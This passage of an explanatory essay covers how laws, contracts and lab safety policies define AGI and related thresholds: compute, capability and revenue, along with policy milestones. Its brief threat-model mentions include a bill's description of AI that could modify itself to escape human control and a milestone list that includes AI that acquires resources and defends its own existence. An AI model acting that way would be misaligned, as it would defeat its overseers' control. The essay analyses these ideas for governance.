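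In a contract dispute, a judge mainly asks what the parties meant by their words, so a court would not have had to settle what intelligence is. GPT-4 would almost certainly have failed the charter's definition, since even the much stronger models of 2026 do not outperform people at most paid work. The reported profit definition describes intelligence poorly, but it would probably have been easier to apply in court than the charter's, because the judge would have needed evidence about OpenAI's likely earnings, which accountants can at least argue about using figures.

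### What lawmakers use instead of AGI

The main laws on advanced AI avoid the term "AGI". The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates the "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not compare the model's performance with people's, so it covers models far short of AGI. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times as many operations.

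The Act imposes stricter duties, including safety testing and incident reporting, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

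California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting both original training and later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required both the same number of operations and a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output.

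Some proposed legislation does define a system beyond these thresholds. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, describes "artificial superintelligence" by three features:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
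- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The second feature is close to common definitions of AGI, so the bill uses "superintelligence" for systems that many researchers would not consider beyond human level. A court would also face much the same difficulties with "long stretches", "most" and "plausibly" as with the charter. But the bill's duty to submit systems for testing depends on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which a developer can count, and superintelligence is one of the outcomes the testing programme would look for.

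An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The main definition of AI in federal law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so an official document could call a spam filter "Super Intelligence". Anyone who uses the term in a contract with a federal agency should define it there, because the agency may otherwise read it as meaning any AI.

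### Compute, capability and revenue thresholds

A threshold based on computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just below the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A regulator can check the figure against the developer's chips and cloud bills without settling what counts as intelligence.

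The weakness of a fixed threshold is that the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 27 months, or 3.3 halvings. The threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to catch. It would also cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper.

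Training compute is also only part of what makes a system capable. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had built GPT-5, the stronger model, with less compute. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work as lawmakers intend. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend a more limited use of thresholds, to identify models that deserve closer examination. Hooker's argument is strong against relying on compute alone but much weaker against using it as a first filter.

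Capability thresholds concern the danger or benefit itself. A government worried about attacks on power stations can ask whether a system can carry one out, regardless of the system's size. But nobody knows the answer until the model exists, and a model may fail a test only because the testers used a poor harness. A change of harness like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would be enough to reverse a legal finding. A developer that faces burdensome duties above the threshold also has a reason not to look for the best harness.

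Revenue is the easiest of the three to audit, and a revenue threshold spares universities and small companies from rules they could not afford to follow. But the threshold is nearly useless for detecting a dangerous system. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Under a rule based only on revenue, such a company could train the world's most capable model and remain exempt.

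The three measures work better together than separately. A law can use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, capability to decide which safeguards a model needs, and revenue to adjust the paperwork. Even the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft combined AGI with limits on computing power. OpenAI explained that these limits would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone declared that AGI had been achieved.

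### Safety policies that name capabilities

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. OpenAI would have to define AGI, forecast the rival's progress and approve the rival's values, and at each step it would have a commercial reason to decide that the commitment doesn't apply. Demis Hassabis's forecast for AGI comes close to meeting the condition, and OpenAI still competes with his company, Google DeepMind.

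Newer safety policies use particular capabilities as conditions instead of AGI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. In the last area, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Deciding whether a model has reached this level still takes judgment, but researchers can measure how much faster they finish projects with the model than without it.

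Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The October 2024 version set it at two years of progress in one year, measured by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year (35 × 35 = 1,225).

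On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

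METR had published related evidence five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This supports the finding but does not establish it under the 2024 wording, which used a different measure and an earlier comparison period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions may be justified, but they mean that outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

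Developers can sensibly apply a safety rule before they know that a model is dangerous. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, while failing to have them when a model is dangerous does 20. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 20*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them. Safeguards are therefore worth having once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Ending a partner's licence on a 5% chance that AGI had arrived would be unreasonable, because the partner loses as much from a wrong "yes" as the developer loses from a wrong "no". A contract should therefore require more evidence than a safety policy, even if both use the same test.

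### Milestones that may come before AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI uses ten cognitive abilities, distinguish AGI from six other milestones:

- Pandemic AI can design and produce new infectious agents capable of causing a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks in many stages on critical infrastructure such as power grids.
- Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
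- Recursive AI can do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI without human help.
- Superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.
- Replacement AI does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

The first four do not require AGI. A system could be an expert at attacking computers but have no lasting memory, so it would not be an AGI under the same paper's definition. GPT-6 Astra's abilities are already very uneven. Without its safeguards, it had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the hacking test, but it failed most freelance projects. That score does not show that Astra can disable a power grid, but a government that waited for AGI before regulating cyberattacks could easily be too late.

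The milestones can also come after AGI. A system might match a well-educated adult in every ability and still be unable to run a whole AI laboratory, because most well-educated adults could not either. A rule about automated AI research should therefore refer to recursive AI rather than AGI. The rule would still need a test for recursive AI, since "much more advanced" and "without human help" are as open to dispute as the terms in the charter.

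### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers would abandon AGI as a goal altogether. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

1. The illusion of consensus: people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing.
2. Supercharging bad science: vague goals make it harder to design experiments that could prove a claim wrong.
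3. Presuming value-neutrality: people treat a choice about what machines should do as purely technical, although it involves political and ethical values.
4. The goal lottery: a goal wins because of funding, fashion or luck and not on its merits.
5. Generality debt: developers rely on a system's promised generality to postpone decisions about what it is for.
6. Normalized exclusion: the people who set the goal leave out other disciplines and the communities that the technology will affect.

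They recommend more specific goals, more than one of them, and a wider range of people to choose them.

The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement shows the first trap, because the contract depended on the term "AGI" and the two chief executives had no shared definition of it. The fifth trap appears in OpenAI's plan for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, intend to "define what that means" when the time comes. This goal does not mention AGI, so dropping the term would not prevent the mistake. Replacing it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" would not help either if nobody specified the tasks.

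The argument for keeping the term AGI is that lists of specific capabilities leave some out. A policy on weapons, hacking and AI research would not cover a system that learned to manipulate financial markets or replaced most office workers in a year. People who worry about AGI often worry about the breadth of its abilities, and having a word for that breadth reminds them to consider dangers they have not listed. As a research goal, AGI also encourages work on abilities such as lasting memory, which a company selling a single product might neglect.

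A broad term is useful for warnings as well. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Many of the signatories would probably disagree about the exact threshold for superintelligence, but they could object to the general direction of AI development without settling it. A legislature would have to define that threshold to enforce the ban.

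Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue persuasively that AGI should not be the only goal of a research field, but their argument is much stronger against using AGI as a condition than against using the word at all. People can still do useful work toward a vague goal and refine it as they learn more, but the parties to a contract usually discover that they meant different things only when money is due. A law or contract can therefore mention AGI in its preamble to explain its purpose, as long as the clauses that change rights or duties refer to something a judge can check.

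### A drafting checklist

Anyone drafting such a clause should be able to answer five questions before signing it. These questions overlap with Aguilera Briones's audit of who controls a definition.

1. Who declares that the condition has come true? If only one party can, that party can also stay silent when a declaration would cost it money. It is safer to let either side request a test, with a limit of perhaps one request a year. In a safety policy, a regulator or outside evaluator should be able to request one too.
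2. Who verifies it? Name the judges or the method of choosing them at the start, along with who pays them, how long they have and how many must agree. Give them access to the model and the right to publish their reasons, with a narrow exception for dangerous details.
3. By what test? Settle the same details as for a forecast question, and state whether unreleased systems count. If the real concern is automated AI research or lost jobs, test for that and leave AGI out.
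4. Who gains, and how much? Estimate what each party would receive from a "yes" and from a "no". If the difference is very large, replace the single threshold with several smaller ones. In the earlier example, a 20% share of $60 billion could fall by five percentage points at each of four pass marks, so that a dispute over a borderline result would concern $3 billion a year instead of $12 billion.
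5. Who may revise it? Tests wear out, so the clause needs a procedure for replacing them. Require the consent of both parties or of a neutral body, and rescore older systems on the new test, as METR did. Add a final date on which the rights change whatever the machines can do, as OpenAI and Microsoft did for research methods in 2025 and for payments in 2026.
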